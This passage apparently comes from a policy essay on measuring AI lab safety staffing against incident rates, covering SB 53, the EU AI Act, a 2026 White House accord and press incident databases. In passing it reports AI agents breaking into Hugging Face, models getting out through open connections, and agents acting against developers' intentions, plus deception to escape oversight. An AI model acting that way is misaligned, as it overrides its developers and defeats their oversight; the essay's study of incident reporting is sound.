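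These are minimum numbers, because incidents at labs are not fully independent. One open internet connection can let several models out. If a shared fault usually caused three incidents, a study would need about three times as many incidents. Skipped tests, detection times and planted faults are more useful for a single lab because it can collect hundreds of them in a year.

### What platforms and labs must report

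The best public record of safety staffing covers only moderators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users to publish every six months how many people moderate content in each official EU language. They must also publish the median time they take to act on reports of illegal content and how many decisions they reverse after complaints.

Researchers can use these reports to compare languages within one platform, which they need to do to study X's regional cuts and TikTok's Berlin cuts. But the counts leave out engineers and investigators. Such a report on Twitter's first seven months under Musk would have shown the 13 percent loss of moderators but not the 80 percent loss of safety engineers. Moderators who work in two languages can also appear in the counts for both. Because the platforms measure their own response times, outsiders would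 still have to sample what users saw.

The rules for AI labs focus on incidents and don't require comparable staffing figures. California's SB 53, the first American state law of its kind, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the term narrowly. Losing control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make it work), counts only if it results in death or injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk. It includes a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

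Before SB 53 passed, amendments narrowed some of its incident categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The effect became clear after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when the state said that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

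The threshold excludes the best-known lab incident of 2026, so the reported numbers will be very small. The first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that readers won't be able to tell which models were involved, so nobody outside the government could match the incidents to a staff cut at a particular lab. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers may report incidents with smaller models but don't have to, so the count could fall simply because labs learn to train good models with less computing power.

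California could make its incident reports much more informative by adding a few questions to the form. The form must already cover the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state could track late discovery by also asking when the developer discovered the incident and who noticed it first. It could begin to study staffing by asking how many people were responsible for the safeguard that failed, and how many had been a year earlier. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and could try different reporting forms.

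California's SB 53 may also provide some evidence on whether staff still speak up. From January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish yearly totals of the reports that lab employees make under the law's whistleblower rules. A fall after a wave of dismissals could mean that employees were afraid to report, or that they had less to report.

EU rules cover more kinds of incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property or the environment, as well as deaths, serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure, according to DLA Piper (2025). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act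 Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

The same event could therefore be a reportable incident under the EU's rules but not under California's. A researcher combining the two sources would need the reports themselves, not just totals, to apply one definition to both. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, will add no reports until they take effect. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives their new starting dates as December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028.

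### Safety teams and auditors by 31 December

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent board committee oversees all of this.

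Each company has agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to have" its board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

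The accord is meant to increase safety staff, so it could test the same theories in reverse. But the commitments published in December set no minimum size for the internal team. A company could meet the deadline by relabeling its existing safety staff as the new team, and researchers would record an increase that never happened. Each company could prevent this by publishing how many people joined the team, how many of them came from other safety jobs, and who took over those jobs.

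If the new teams are real, there is about a 70 percent chance that the number of incidents these six companies disclose will rise in the first half of 2027, even if their models behave no worse. More people will be looking for incidents, and they will have a board committee to report to. Recorded injuries at large American plants rose for a similar reason after the record-keeping fines of the late 1980s. A journalist who compared 2027 with 2026 could easily mistake the increase for evidence that the accord had failed.

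Comparing the six companies that acted by the same date with those that did not sign would also be a weak natural experiment, because the two groups probably differ in what they build and how closely the press follows them. Auditors could learn more by running the same search over each company's transcripts from 2026 and 2027. They could also report how many planted faults each company caught, which would give six comparable figures without waiting for a disaster.

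### Databases that count news stories

Public databases of AI incidents are attractive for this research because they are free and cover many companies. But most of them depend on press reports, so they record what journalists noticed. The OECD's monitor, for example, builds its entries from news articles and uses AI to classify them.

The OECD monitor's entry on the staffing change at OpenAI, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, presents the disbanding of the preparedness team as fact, although OpenAI denies it. The AI-generated explanation classes the event as a hazard because no harm had been reported and the loss of oversight could plausibly lead to some. That is a defensible reading of the OECD's definitions. But anyone who counted hazards and incidents together would add one to OpenAI's total for the reorganisation itself, which would make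 staff cuts appear to cause incidents.

Such entries are easy to delete, but correcting for press attention is much harder. Suppose a lab has 20 minor incidents a year and newspapers normally report a quarter of them. After a controversial layoff, more reporters follow the company and former employees are more willing to talk, so newspapers report half. The database count doubles from 5 to 10 with no change in the lab's safety. Coverage of one dramatic incident can raise the count for a whole industry in the same way. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press chronology, covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, but it starts with the attack on Hugging Face, although similar behaviour had happened before then with little publicity.

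Many incidents may never reach the news. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented dozens of cases across the major companies in which agents acted against their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent investigators examine the worst. Such a log could supply the 23 incidents needed to detect a doubling in the incident rate, and perhaps eventually the 200 needed to detect a 30 percent rise, as long as companies recorded minor cases the same way before and after their staff changed.

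Press databases are more dependable for events so large that journalists would almost always report them, and for finding cases to study in detail. Researchers could also use them to check a company's own log. If an incident in the press is missing from the log, the company either missed it or left it out. The share of press-reported incidents missing from the log is a rough measure of how much else it lacks, and that share should rise after the company cuts the staff who keep the log.
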